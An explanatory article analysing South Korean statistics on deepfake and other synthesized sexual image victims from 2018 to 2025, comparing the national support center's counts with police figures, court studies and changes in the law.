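# Counts of deepfake sexual image victims in South Korea since 2018

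## What the Center counts and how a victim enters the figures

The state-funded Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center in Seoul helps people whose sexual images have spread online without their consent, or may do so. Some of these images are real recordings. Others are fakes made from ordinary photographs, often with artificial intelligence (AI), and Koreans usually call these deepfakes. Each year the Center publishes how many people it helped and what kinds of abuse they had suffered. Its category for fakes, "synthesis/editing", had 69 entries in 2018, the year the Center opened, and 1,384 in 2024. These figures are a rough count of deepfake victims, and officials and journalists often quote them as one, but an entry is not quite the same as a person, and the category also covers fakes made without AI.

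### The Center

In 2016 and 2017 South Korea had a series of scandals over "revenge pornography" and hidden cameras in water parks and subway station toilets. Many victims had to pay to have the images removed. The government announced a plan against digital sex crime in September 2017 and opened the Center on 30 April 2018, according to *Placing Survivors First* (Hwang, Han and Kim, 2025), a history of the Korean system written for the United Nations Development Programme. The Korea Women's Human Rights Institute, a public body under the gender equality ministry, runs the Center. It started with 16 contract workers and a budget of 740 million won, and by August 2025 it had 41 staff and a budget of about 4.4 billion won.

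English sources use several names for the Center. It opened as the Advocacy Center for Online Sexual Abuse Victims, or ACOSAV. A 2024 amendment gave it its own legal basis, and in 2025 it became the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, with regional centers in all 17 provinces and cities. Newspapers that translate from Korean also call it the "Central Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center".

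The Center's main work is getting clients' images deleted. Staff search for the images, ask websites to remove them and keep checking whether they reappear. They also counsel clients by telephone and online, but not face to face, so the Center refers clients to other institutions, usually near where they live, for legal help, medical care, therapy or help with a police complaint.

### The scandal of 2024

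Sexual fakes were a small part of this work until 2024. Most Koreans had thought of them as a problem for K-pop singers and other celebrities, according to 백 and 박 (Baek and Park, 2025) in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a paper on deepfake sex crime for a Gyeonggi Province research foundation. In May 2024 the broadcaster JTBC reported on a case at Seoul National University. Two graduates had made some 2,000 sexual fakes between July 2021 and April 2024 and posted them in dozens of group chats on the messaging app Telegram. There were 61 victims, 12 of them from the university.

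A similar case at Inha University became public in August. Fifteen men had turned photographs of 17 female students into about 90 fakes and shared them about 270 times. After lists of primary and secondary schools with suspected victims appeared on social media on 25 August, the university scandal grew into a panic about schoolchildren.

The government formed a task force of ministries and agencies on 30 August. The police began a crackdown, parliament toughened the law on sexual deepfakes, and in November the ministries published a joint plan covering punishment, platforms, victim support and education. The Asia Business Daily reported that the Center set up a deepfake team in August to provide urgent counseling and deletion and to collect evidence from Telegram.

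### From a call for help to a line in a table

Seo-yeon, a hypothetical 21-year-old student, hears from a friend that a Telegram group is sharing nude pictures with her face on them, which somebody made from her Instagram photographs. A stranger then messages her and threatens to send them to her parents. Her route through the system follows the procedure that Hwang and colleagues describe.

A victim can call the women's emergency hotline, 1366, use the Center's website or go to the police. If she feels unable to do any of these, a relative, lawyer or counselor may report for her. A counselor at the Center asks what has happened and what she needs, secures copies of the pictures and prepares the paperwork for deletion.

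Her case also receives one or more harm types, the Center's categories of abuse. 백 and 박 reproduce the definitions and the figures for 2024:

| Harm type | What it covers | Entries in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal filming | Sexual recording of a person without consent, for instance with a hidden camera | 4,182 |
| Synthesis/editing | Altering ordinary images of a person into sexual ones | 1,384 |
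| Distribution | Spreading sexual images without consent, even if the person agreed to the recording | 2,890 |
| Distribution threat | Threatening to spread sexual images | 2,244 |
| Distribution anxiety | Fear that sexual images are circulating or will circulate | 4,358 |
| Cyberbullying | Sexual harassment by phone or online, including unwanted sexual images | 354 |
| Other | Problems outside the Center's remit, such as hacked accounts and impersonation | 1,421 |

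The categories describe what a victim goes through and do not always correspond to crimes. Distribution anxiety, the largest category in 2024, has no matching offense in Korean law.

Seo-yeon is one victim with at least two entries, because she clearly belongs under both synthesis/editing and distribution threat. She may also have a third, under distribution. This is uncertain because the Center's examples of distribution all involve sexual images of the real person, and the article of law it lists beside synthesis/editing already covers both making a fake and spreading it.

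The staff then start the deletion work. If they find no sign that the pictures have spread, they monitor the web in case they do. If the pictures are already out, they ask the website and its hosting company to delete them. They can also ask the media regulator to block access, and refer an illegal site to the police. *Placing Survivors First* describes a case similar to Seo-yeon's, in which "Ms. A" found that somebody had combined her everyday photographs with sexual images and was circulating the result as Telegram stickers. The Center traced the outside platform where the stickers had been made and sent deletion requests to its administrator and its host. A regional center near her workplace arranged counseling, medical help and legal advice.

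The Center cannot always get images deleted. A 33-year-old member of the military told the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026), that fakes of her had circulated on encrypted apps that the Center's specialists could not reach. The Center still helped her, including with money for a trauma diagnosis that she could use in court. A person can evidently be a client of the Center even if no images are taken down, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how many fakes the staff removed.

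Support lasts at least three years, and the Center can extend it. During that time the staff look for new uploads and send the client interim, annual and final reports. If Seo-yeon first called in 2024, she is a new victim in that year's figures. If the staff are still watching for her pictures in 2025, she is a continuing victim in that year's figures, and both annual totals include her.

The annual totals for 2018 to 2024 add up to 42,594 victims, but Hwang and colleagues put the number of individuals at 29,976, which is the sum of only the new victims each year. In 2024 the Center helped 10,305 people, of whom 6,507 were new.

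The counts by harm type also seem to include victims from earlier years, because the Center compares its 2024 entries with all 10,305 victims, not just the new ones. Some of the 1,384 entries for synthesis/editing therefore presumably belong to people whose fakes first surfaced in 2023 or earlier. 백 and 박 give a total of 2,757 synthesis/editing entries since 2018, but the number of different people is probably lower because the same person can be counted in more than one year.

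### Entries and people

The Center recorded 16,833 harm-type entries for its 10,305 victims in 2024, or about 1.6 each. Synthesis/editing accounted for 1,384 of these entries, or 8.2%, which is the share shown in the official tables. If each of these 1,384 entries stands for a different person, about 13% of the Center's clients that year sought help over a fake, possibly along with something else. The 13% figure is more useful for readers who want to know about victims.

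The 13% figure assumes that counselors enter a person only once under each type. If Seo-yeon discovered that two men had made fakes of her, months apart, it is unclear whether counselors would record one synthesis/editing entry or two. 백 and 박 give no rule on this alongside the tables they reproduce. If double entries are possible, the count of 1,384 could represent fewer people, and 13% is an upper limit. Double entries would have to be very common to change the percentage much, though.

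The same uncertainty explains why one number appears sometimes as "cases" and sometimes as "victims". Korean tables use *myeong* to count people and *geon* to count cases or items, and they give the harm types in *geon*. English reports mix the two units. *Digital Sex Crimes*, an Asia Business Daily article on the 2025 figures, reports that synthesis/editing affected women in 1,581 "cases" and men in 35, but a few paragraphs earlier it reports that teenagers and people in their twenties were 91.2% of synthesis/editing "victims". The words are interchangeable if nobody can have two entries under one type, but because that is uncertain, "entries" is the safer term for the annual figures.

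Other announcements count people. Kim, in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, cites 781 people who asked the Center for help over deepfakes between 1 January and 25 August 2024, 288 of them minors. 백 and 박 list a larger figure, 1,807 synthesis/editing victims, under the year 2024, which would mean more victims than entries. Their source is an August 2025 press release about "the past year", and elsewhere they link the same 1,807 people to the dedicated deepfake team's work. The most likely explanation is that the figure covers roughly the team's first twelve months, from August 2024, rather than the calendar year, so it should not replace the 1,384.

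### Why the category is not a count of AI fakes

The Center's category covers any ordinary image of a person that somebody has turned into a sexual one, whether with a generative model or by pasting the face onto another body in image-editing software. This is broader than the strict meaning of "deepfake", which requires the use of AI. Human Rights Now, a Japanese organization that studied the Korean system in 2025, uses the strict meaning and explains the word as a blend of "deep learning" and "fake".

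The practice is also older than the current tools. In the mid-2010s Koreans already called it *jiin neungyok*, or "acquaintance humiliation", a term 백 and 박 criticize for taking the offender's point of view. Lawmakers later chose "false video" for the criminal offense, while support centers settled on "synthesis/editing" because it describes how the material is made. "Deepfake sex crime" is now the popular term for all of it. 백 and 박 worry that this term will lead people to think that only AI fakes are illegal. Readers of the statistics may also wrongly assume that every entry involves AI.

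The category could also miss some AI abuse. The Center's definition and the criminal law both start from an existing image of the victim, but a model can now produce a sexual picture of a recognizable person without using any particular photograph. 백 and 박 expect more such pictures as offenders look for ways around the law. It is unclear how a counselor would classify them.

The Center's harm-type table puts all synthesis/editing in a single column, without a breakdown by technique, so it doesn't show how much of it is AI. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of court rulings that 백 and 박 summarize.

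Han Min-kyung (2024) examined 124 first-instance rulings, with 129 defendants, in which courts considered the false-video offense created in 2020. All the defendants were men, and all but one of the victims were women. Much of the material was crude edits or images involving the offender's bodily fluids, and sophisticated deepfakes were not typical. Han concluded that the broader legal term suits these crimes better than "deepfake".

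Cho Hye-min (2025) analyzed 152 first-instance rulings and recorded how offenders had obtained their fakes:

| How the offender obtained the fake | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Commissioned it through social media or Telegram | 22.6% |
| Used a phone app | 13.8% |
| Used Photoshop | 8.8% |
| Used a Telegram bot (an automated account that returns an altered picture) | 1.3% |

These shares add up to less than half, so they don't cover the method used in most cases. They also don't separate AI from other techniques. The phone apps may or may not have used AI, and an offender who ordered a fake from a stranger may not have known how the stranger made it. The firmest conclusion from Cho's numbers is that many offenders needed no skill of their own, because they could pay or ask somebody else.

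Both studies show that a substantial part of what Korean courts treat as false-video crime has involved simple methods, but their proportions can't be assumed to hold for the Center's clients. A ruling requires an offender whom the police have found and prosecutors have charged, while many people who come to the Center have no idea who made the pictures. Entertainers made up 25.8% of victims in Cho's rulings, and there is no reason to expect a similar share among people who call a public helpline. Probably the biggest problem is that courts often rule on fakes that are years old. In the Seoul National University case, for example, the first images dated from 2021. Han's study appeared in the year of the scandal, too early to provide much evidence about the tools behind the entries of 2024 and 2025.

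The evidence for those later clients is mainly the impressions of staff. Kim Yun-hee, a deletion specialist at the Center, told AFP in a July 2026 report carried by The Straits Times that since the previous year staff had seen more and more deepfakes of ordinary women and girls, and that the images had become far more sophisticated. Her account is consistent with a growing share of AI fakes but does not measure that share.

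## The yearly figures from 2018 to 2025

Synthesis/editing entries rose from 69 in 2018 to 1,616 in 2025. They first peaked in 2020, halved in 2021 and did not pass the 2020 figure until 2023. More than two-thirds of all the entries are from 2024 and 2025.

| Year | People helped, all harm types | Entries, all harm types | Synthesis/editing entries | Share of entries | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
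| 2018 (from 30 April) | 1,315 | 2,289 | 69 | 3.0% | |
| 2019 | 2,087 | 4,114 | 144 | 3.5% | +109% |
| 2020 | 4,973 | 6,983 | 349 | 5.0% | +142% |
| 2021 | 6,952 | 10,353 | 176 | 1.7% | −50% |
| 2022 | 7,979 | 12,727 | 212 | 1.7% | +20% |
| 2023 | 8,983 | 14,565 | 423 | 2.9% | +100% |
| 2024 | 10,305 | 16,833 | 1,384 | 8.2% | +227% |
| 2025 | 10,637 | about 17,600 | 1,616 | 9.2% | +17% |

백 and 박 reproduce the harm-type figures up to 2024 from the Center's own report, and The Asia Business Daily gives the 2025 count and share. The total of 17,600 entries for 2025 is estimated from that share. Choi (2025), in the Korea Herald story *Digital sex crime victims surpass 10,000 in Korea, majority in teens, 20s*, misdated the 2024 figures, placing both the 10,305 victims and the 1,384 entries in 2023.

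### Growth since 2018

Asia Economy's *Shadows of the AI Era* (2025) reported that harm from synthesis/editing had increased 20-fold in six years, which matches the rise from 69 entries in 2018 to 1,384 in 2024. However, the Center opened on 30 April 2018, so the 2018 count covers only 246 days. At the same daily rate, a full year would have brought about 102 entries, and the 2024 count is 13.5 times that. The same correction reduces the growth from 2018 to 2025 from 23-fold to just under 16-fold.

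One of the press comparisons happens to avoid this problem. The Korea Times' *Deepfake crime victims reported to state-run support center tops 2,000* (2024) described the 781 victims who sought the center's help between 1 January and 25 August 2024 as an 11-fold increase over 2018. The comparison is nearly fair because the 2024 count covers 238 days and the 2018 count covers 246.

Even the annualized figure is a poor base for comparison. The Center was new in 2018, so few people can have known about it and it had no victims continuing from an earlier year. By 2024 it was helping nearly eight times as many people, counting all kinds of abuse, so some of the growth in its count of deepfake victims comes from the growth of the Center.

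One way to allow for this is to divide the synthesis/editing entries by the number of people helped. There were 5 entries per 100 people in 2018, 13 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. On this measure fakes have roughly tripled since 2018, and the part-year doesn't matter because it affects both numbers. But anything that brings in more victims of other abuse, such as a police referral of a large hidden-camera case, makes fakes look rarer.

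### The peak of 2020

Synthesis/editing entries rose 142% in 2020, to 349, roughly in line with the number of people the Center helped, which rose 138% according to Han (2021) in *Victims of Digital Sex Crimes Including Illegal Filming Double*. There were about 7 entries per 100 people in both 2019 and 2020.

The fall in 2021 is harder to understand, because the Center helped 40% more people than in 2020 but recorded half as many fakes. Press coverage of the two annual reports doesn't explain the drop. The Korea Times' *Number of male victims of digital sex crimes doubles* (2022), for instance, focused on the rise in male victims, which the gender equality ministry attributed to illegal filming. Changes in the law should, if anything, have raised the count of fakes, because from July 2021 the Center had firmer legal grounds for deleting them and victims' representatives could also request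 deletion.

Part of the fall may be due to how cases were recorded. In 2021, Kang Deuk-gu, a member of parliament, obtained figures for 2018 to September 2021 from the institute that runs the Center. *Teen Victims of Digital Sex Crimes Increased Tenfold Over Three Years* (Han, 2021) lists them by harm type, with 779 entries for "photo synthesis". The counts for 2018 to 2020 add up to 562, which leaves 217 for the first nine months of 2021, but the later table has only 176 for the whole year.

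A running total can't shrink unless somebody revises it or changes the definition. The same subtraction gives 653 cyberbullying entries by September 2021, but the later table lists only 533 for the full year. The other five types show no such discrepancy. The Center's staff most likely moved some entries out of these two categories before finalizing the yearly figures, though Kang's figures may have used slightly different categories from the start.

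If the figure of 217 had been kept and the pace had continued, the 2021 total would have been about 290, a fall of 17% rather than 50%. The fall is therefore weak evidence that offenders made fakes of fewer people that year.

The count recovered slowly to 212 in 2022, then doubled to 423 in 2023, when the total number of people helped grew by only 12.6%. According to Asia Economy's *Support for Digital Sexual Crime Victims* (2024), the institute attributed the overall growth to its own searches for sexual images of children, closer cooperation with police and prosecutors, and more referrals from regional counseling centers. These could bring in victims of any kind of abuse, and they don't obviously explain why the number of deepfake victims grew eight times as fast as the total. Deepfakes were already a growing share of the Center's work in the year before the scandal.

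### Before and after 25 August 2024

The Korea Times reported 781 victims from the start of 2024, the year of the scandal, to 25 August, and a cumulative total of 2,154 since 2018. That total is exactly the sum of the 781 and the annual counts for earlier years, so the 781 belongs to the same series as the annual counts. Subtracting it from the full-year count of 1,384 leaves 603 victims for the rest of 2024.

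| Period | Days | Entries | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 365 | 423 | 1.2 |
| 1 January to 25 August 2024 | 238 | 781 | 3.3 |
| 26 August to 31 December 2024 | 128 | 603 | 4.7 |

The date is useful because the lists of schools appeared on social media that day and publicity peaked in the following weeks. Publicity can raise the count without any new abuse, since people who see the news may search for fakes of themselves or learn that the Center exists. But it did not cause the whole increase, because the daily rate before the panic was already nearly three times that of 2023. At that rate, the year would have ended with about 1,200 entries.

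The 2024 count was about 960 entries higher than it would have been at the 2023 rate. About 505 of the extra entries came before the cut-off and 455 after it, so slightly more than half of the rise preceded the height of the publicity.

That narrow majority might not hold without the people who came because of earlier publicity. The 781 probably includes some who came because of the Inha University case, which became public earlier in August. Others may have come after JTBC's report on Seoul National University in May.

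Counting continuing victims creates a bigger problem. Someone whose case is still open on 1 January presumably enters the new year's total almost at once, which makes the early months look busier than they were. The 2021 totals for all harm types fit this pattern. Han reported 5,695 victims by the end of September, and the final figure was 6,952. That leaves 1,257 for the last quarter, a much lower daily rate.

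The Center had 3,798 continuing victims in 2024, equal to 42% of the number it helped in 2023. If deepfake victims continued at the same rate, about 180 of the 781 were continuing victims and 600 were new. That makes 2.5 new victims a day before the cut-off and 4.7 after it, compared with about 0.9 in 2023. By this rough estimate, slightly less than half of the increase in new victims over 2023 came before the cut-off.

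It is therefore unclear which part of 2024 contributed more to the rise. It is safer to conclude that a large increase was under way before the panic about schools, because even the corrected rate for January to August is almost three times the 2023 rate. Only monthly figures could show how much of the increase came before the first publicity in May.

### The rise in 2025

The count rose by another 16.8% in 2025, more slowly than before, but the number of people coming to the Center about fakes for the first time may well have fallen.

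The Asia Business Daily reported that, across all harm types, new victims fell by 10.3% in 2025 and continuing victims rose by 26.3%. Combined with the annual totals of 10,305 victims in 2024 and 10,637 in 2025, these percentages imply about 6,500 new and 3,800 continuing victims in 2024, and about 5,800 new and 4,800 continuing victims in 2025. The 2024 estimate agrees with the 6,507 new victims that Hwang and colleagues give.

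There seems to be no official split between new and continuing victims for synthesis/editing, but the general figures allow a rough estimate. The 4,800 continuing victims in 2025 equalled 47% of the people helped in 2024. If the same ratio held for synthesis/editing victims, about 640 of the 1,616 entries in 2025 belonged to continuing victims and 970 to new ones. The correction for 2024 in the previous section leaves about 1,200 new victims in that year. The number of new victims would then have fallen by roughly a fifth while the published count rose.

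New deepfake cases fell in 2025 if more than about 30% of the 2024 entries carried over, and rose if fewer did. The proportion may have been high, because 603 of the 1,384 entries came in the last four months of 2024 and many of those cases must still have been open in January. But some people who called during the panic may have wanted only a check and needed no further help. A fall in new cases seems more likely than a rise, though the published figures don't show which happened.

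The last two annual reports came out in April, so the count for 2026 will probably appear in April 2027. In November 2026, *지웠더니 또 나왔다…올해 디지털성범죄 피해 지원 30만건 넘어섰다* (김, 2026) reported that support for digital sex crime victims had passed 300,000 cases since January. These cases are services such as counseling sessions and deletion requests. The Center provided about 33 of them per victim in 2025, so the total is a poor measure of the number of victims.

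### Adding up the years

A sum of the annual counts includes victims more than once if they receive support in more than one year, and the overlap can be large. According to Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do Supported 489 Digital Sex Crime Victims Last Year*, 186 of the 489 victims supported by Gyeonggi Province's regional center in 2023 were already receiving support in earlier years.

The Korea Times's figure of 2,154 people who had contacted the national Center over deepfakes is a sum of yearly counts, so it can count the same person more than once. The same is true of the 4,373 total for all eight years in the table. If deepfake victims carried over from year to year at the same rates as other victims, the 4,373 entries would represent a little over 3,100 people. This estimate is probably closer to the actual number of people than the plain sum.

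### The figure of 1,807 victims

The 1,807 victims whom 백 and 박 list under 2024 are most likely from the first twelve months of the Center's deepfake team, starting in August 2024. At the rate of the last four months of 2024, twelve months would bring about 1,720 entries, close to that total. The total doesn't fit calendar year 2024, because it includes 839 people under 20, while the Center's annual table has only 641 synthesis/editing entries for that age group.

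The figure of 1,807 therefore overlaps with the 1,384 for 2024 and the 1,616 for 2025. Comparing it with the 423 for 2023 would give one-year growth of 327% instead of the correct 227%.

### Age and sex

Victims of fakes are younger than the Center's other clients. In 2024, teenagers and people in their twenties accounted for 92.6% of synthesis/editing entries but 78.7% of all the people helped. The figures for 2025 were similar, at 91.2% and 77.6%. 백 and 박 reproduce the full age table for 2024, which shows that teenagers stand out most:

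| Age | People helped, all harm types | Synthesis/editing entries | Entries per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 to 19 | 2,863 | 640 | 22 |
| 20 to 29 | 5,242 | 642 | 12 |
| 30 to 39 | 1,331 | 74 | 6 |
| 40 to 49 | 454 | 16 | 4 |
| 50 and over | 261 | 9 | 3 |
| Unknown | 143 | 2 | 1 |

Assuming one entry per person, more than a fifth of the teenagers who came to the Center had problems that included a fake sexual image, compared with about an eighth of people in their twenties. Not all the teenagers were children, since the group includes 18- and 19-year-olds.

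The difference between the sexes is even larger. Of the 1,616 entries in 2025, 1,581 were for women and 35 for men, a ratio of 45 to one. The 1,807 victims recorded by the deepfake team were also 97% female. By contrast, men made up almost a quarter of all the people the Center helped in 2025, and the ratio of women to men for the distribution of sexual images was only five to one.

Changes in victims' ages over time are much less reliable, because many earlier clients gave no age. The share who gave none was 43.5% in 2020 and, according to Asia Economy's *Digital Sex Crime Victims Increased Sixfold in 4 Years* (2023), 53.3% in 2022. It then dropped to about 7% in 2023. As a result, the recorded number of victims in their twenties, across all harm types, tripled from 1,450 to 4,517 in one year, although the Center helped only 1,004 more people in total. Choi described the share of people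 in their twenties as "rising steeply" from 18.2% in 2022 to 50.2% in the newer data, but most of that rise must come from better records.

*Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) compares 111 victims aged 19 or younger in 2018 with 3,052 in 2025, again for all harm types. Because the 2018 figure covers only part of the year, annualizing it reduces the increase to between 18- and 19-fold. The increase would be smaller still if any of the 2018 victims who did not give their age were teenagers.

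## Police case statistics and why they differ

South Korean police publish at least three figures on deepfake sex crime: the cases people report to them, the offenses they record in the annual crime statistics, and the suspects they catch. News stories quote any of these as the police figure, but the three don't always move in the same direction. From 2021 to 2023, reports rose by 15% and suspects by 54%, while recorded offenses fell by 35%. The Center's synthesis/editing entries rose by 140% over the same period.

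| Year | Reports | Recorded false-video offenses | Suspects caught | Teenagers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | 31 | | |
| 2021 | 156 | 259 | 78 | 51 |
| 2022 | 160 | 170 | 85 | 52 |
| 2023 | 180 | 168 | 120 | 91 |
| 2024 | 964 by 25 October | 550 | 506 by 25 October | 411 by 25 October |

백 and 박 compiled these series from police announcements and annual statistics. Only the recorded offenses cover all of 2024. 백 and 박 calculate a 435.6% rise in reports, but this figure is too low because it compares ten months of 2024 with a full earlier year.

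The recorded false-video offenses fall under Article 14-2 of the sexual violence punishment act, which covers editing a person's face, body or voice into a sexual form against their will, or distributing the result. Threats with sexual images fall under Article 14-3 and are counted in a separate column, which lists 823 offenses in 2024 and doesn't separate fake images from real ones. A blackmail case involving a fake may therefore be missing from the false-video column. 백 and 박 also point out that Article 14-2 doesn't cover a post that puts a victim's ordinary photograph beside a stranger's sex video as if both showed the same person.

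Kim uses a fourth series, which counts the false-video cases in which the police reached a decision. There were 229 in 2021, 160 in 2022 and 144 in 2023, and Kim reads this as a fall in the number of cases. But more people reported deepfakes in 2023 than in 2021, so the series is a better measure of how many cases the police finished than of how many occurred. In 2023 the police suspended 55 of the 144 investigations, nearly always because they could not trace the suspect.

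### One incident in several counts

The number of victims in a case can differ from the number of suspects and the number sent to prosecutors. In a case from July 2026, eight boys at a middle school in Gyeonggi Province made sexual fakes from everyday photographs of girls at the school and shared them, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). Police identified ten victims. They sent four of the boys to prosecutors and the other four, who were under 14 and too young for criminal liability, to juvenile court.

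An incident of this size could add the following to each count:

| Count | Units added | What decides the number |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 1 to 10 | Whether the victims report together or separately |
| Recorded false-video offenses | 0 to 10 | Which law the police apply, and whether they enter one offense for the incident or one per victim |
| Suspects caught | 8 | How many of the boys the police identify |
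| Synthesis/editing entries at the Center | 0 to 10 | How many of the girls ask the Center for help |

The ranges assume at most one report, one offense and one entry per victim. All eight boys would count as teenagers, because the Korean age group covers ages 10 to 19 and the police include children under 14 in it. The Center would count any girl still receiving help in 2027 again that year, but the police would have no reason to count the incident twice.

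Police counts look small next to the Center's when a single report covers many victims. Daum's *Deepfake sex crimes spread among teens* (2024) describes a Busan case in which four middle school students made about 80 fakes of 18 students and two teachers. The police would count four suspects, and the Center up to 20 clients. The police count can also be the larger one, because they may catch a dozen people over a single victim when one fake passes through a large chat room.

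### The surge in reports in 2024

There seems to be no published total of reports for the whole of 2024, but police announced running totals up to 25 October. OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) gives 297 cases for January to July. The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024) gives 812 by 25 September, including 367 received since police began a special deepfake crackdown on 28 August. The Phnom Penh Post's *south korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes 80 teens* gives 921 by 14 October, and The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024) gives 964 by 25 October.

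The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* reported 649 cases "from January to November", the latest figure, but this can't be right if there were already 964 in October. The 649 must be the reports since the police crackdown began. The same article gives an average of 6.98 reports a day since then, and at that rate 649 reports take 93 days, which is the time from 28 August to 28 November, counting both dates. Adding the 445 reports from earlier in the year gives a corrected total of 1,094.

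| Period | Days | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 365 | 180 | 0.5 |
| 1 January to 31 July 2024 | 213 | 297 | 1.4 |
| 1 to 27 August | 27 | 148 | 5.5 |
| 28 August to 25 September | 29 | 367 | 12.7 |
| 26 September to 14 October | 19 | 109 | 5.7 |
| 15 to 25 October | 11 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 26 October to 28 November | 34 | 130 | 3.8 |

If reports continued at the November rate, the full-year total was about 1,200, between six and seven times that of 2023.

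The timing of the jump fits the publicity of that August better than it fits the crackdown. Reports had already quadrupled in August before the crackdown started, and they fell by more than two-thirds while it was still going on. But as with the Center's figures, the publicity can't explain the whole rise, because from January to July reports came in at almost three times the 2023 rate.

### The crackdowns of 2025 and 2026

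A wider operation against all cybersexual violence ran from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and overlapped with the deepfake crackdown for five months. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports the results:

| All cybersexual violence | Previous year | 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reported | 3,270 | 4,413 | +35.0% |
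| Cases solved | 2,273 | 3,411 | +50.1% |
| People caught | 2,406 | 3,557 | +47.8% |

False-video offenses were the largest group, with 1,553 cases, or 35.2% of those reported. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, describes the 35.2% as a share of the crimes "detected", the word Financial News uses for solved cases. But 1,553 is 45.5% of the 3,411 solved cases, so the 35.2% must be a share of reported cases.

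Deepfakes made up 35.2% of the cases in the cybercrime teams' crackdown, but they are a much smaller share of digital sex crime as a whole. In the annual crime statistics for 2024, false-video offenses were 3.5% of digital sex crimes, or 550 of 15,688. Those statistics also include 5,858 offenses of sending obscene messages and 5,829 of illegal filming. The crackdown had only 857 illegal-filming cases, presumably because other police units handle cases such as a man caught filming in a subway station.

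The police also give a broader total of 1,827 deepfake cases for the crackdown. It combines the 1,553 false-video offenses with fakes of minors that come under the child protection act, which make up the remaining 274. The four types of offense in the police results add up to exactly 4,413, so each case has only one type, although The Korea Herald wrote that fakes of minors were "counted under both categories". The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes in* (2025) describes a looser category that also includes child exploitation through AI-assisted deception or blackmail. If that is right, some of the 274 cases may not involve a fake.

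The figure of 28,356 from the crackdown is not directly comparable with the Center's figures. Financial News reports it as the number of victims who received support through the Center, but that would be more than two and a half times the number of people the Center helped in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 3,557 for Cyber Sexual Violence... Half of Suspects Are Teenagers* calls them "cases", which is more plausible. They are probably referrals or requests, with many per victim.

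The next crackdown ran from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026. After six months, the police had solved 1,446 cases and caught 1,506 people, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). The final figures, in 이데일리's *`아동성착취물 2000개` 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026), were 3,267 cases and 3,430 people. Both are about 4% lower than a year before, but the operation was 16 days shorter, so the daily rates are almost identical. These totals cover all cybersexual violence, so deepfake cases could still have risen or fallen.

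### Fakes of minors and the missing offenses

The annual statistics list only 550 false-video offenses for 2024, about half the number of reports. This may be because police recorded fakes of minors under the child protection act's provisions on child sexual exploitation material, so those cases appear in a different column.

The figures are compatible with this. Offenses in the child protection column rose by 677, from 1,674 in 2023 to 2,351 in 2024, which is more than the gap of 544 between the 1,094 reports and the 550 offenses. But the column changes mostly for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. It was higher in 2020, at 2,621, when the police recorded just 31 false-video offenses.

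The crackdown results are a better test. The 274 cases under the child protection act were 15% of all deepfake cases. If the same share applied to the 1,094 reports in 2024, about 165 would fall under the act, leaving some 380 cases unexplained. The share may have been higher in 2024, when the panic centered on schools, but it would have to be about half to account for the difference.

Delay probably accounts for much of the rest. At least 649 of the reports arrived after 27 August, and if the police record an offense only after investigating it, many of these would appear in the 2025 statistics. Some reports must also have been about the same chat rooms, or have come from people who were frightened but had not been deepfaked. In 2022 and 2023 the two series were within 12 of each other, which suggests that the gap came from the surge rather than from a permanent difference in what they cover.

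In 2021, the police recorded 103 more offenses than they received reports, which complicates any simple explanation of why the two counts differ. Reports left over from 2020 could explain part of the excess, as could a few reports that each exposed many victims.

Whether a fake of a minor should be counted as a child protection offense depends on what it depicts. South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) set out the test on 14 August 2025 in case 2024Do17801. The defendant had put a minor's face on an unknown woman's naked body. He had also photographed a man's genitals against a photograph of the same victim. Prosecutors wanted a conviction for producing child sexual exploitation material, which carries five years to life in prison. The Seoul High Court had convicted him of the false-video offense, which carries a maximum of seven years under the current law.

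The child protection act covers two kinds of sexual material: material in which a real child or adolescent appears, and material showing a person or "depiction" that viewers would clearly recognize as a minor. The Supreme Court (대법원) held that a composite or deepfake never belongs to the first kind, even if it uses a real child's face, because the maker has created an image and the child does not take part. It can belong to the second kind if it shows the minor in sexual acts. Judges must then weigh the figure's apparent age and physical development, the victim's real age and identity, how the offender made the image, and its setting. The court found that neither picture in the case before it met the definition and dismissed the prosecutors' appeal.

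Two 15-year-olds in the same class could therefore be counted in different columns if an offender put one girl's face on a nude photograph and the other's into a sex video. The ruling may also move cases between columns. If police had been applying the child protection act to nude composites, those cases should now count as false-video offenses, and that column would grow even if the number of fakes did not.

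### Changes in the law

The false-video offense took effect in June 2020, so the 31 offenses for that year cover about six months. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, compares them with the 550 of 2024 and finds a more than 17-fold increase in "reported" crimes. Both figures count recorded offenses, not reports. Annualizing the 2020 figure halves the increase to about ninefold, and even that overstates it, since police and victims were still getting used to a new crime. From 2021, the first full year, to 2024, the increase is 2.1-fold.

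The second break came on 16 October 2024, when the law was amended. Until then, making a sexual fake was a false-video offense only if the maker intended to distribute it. 백 and 박 report that judges in the rulings Han Min-kyung studied read this requirement strictly, and that it often decided whether a defendant was guilty. The amendment removed the requirement, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and made possessing, buying, storing or watching a sexual fake a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

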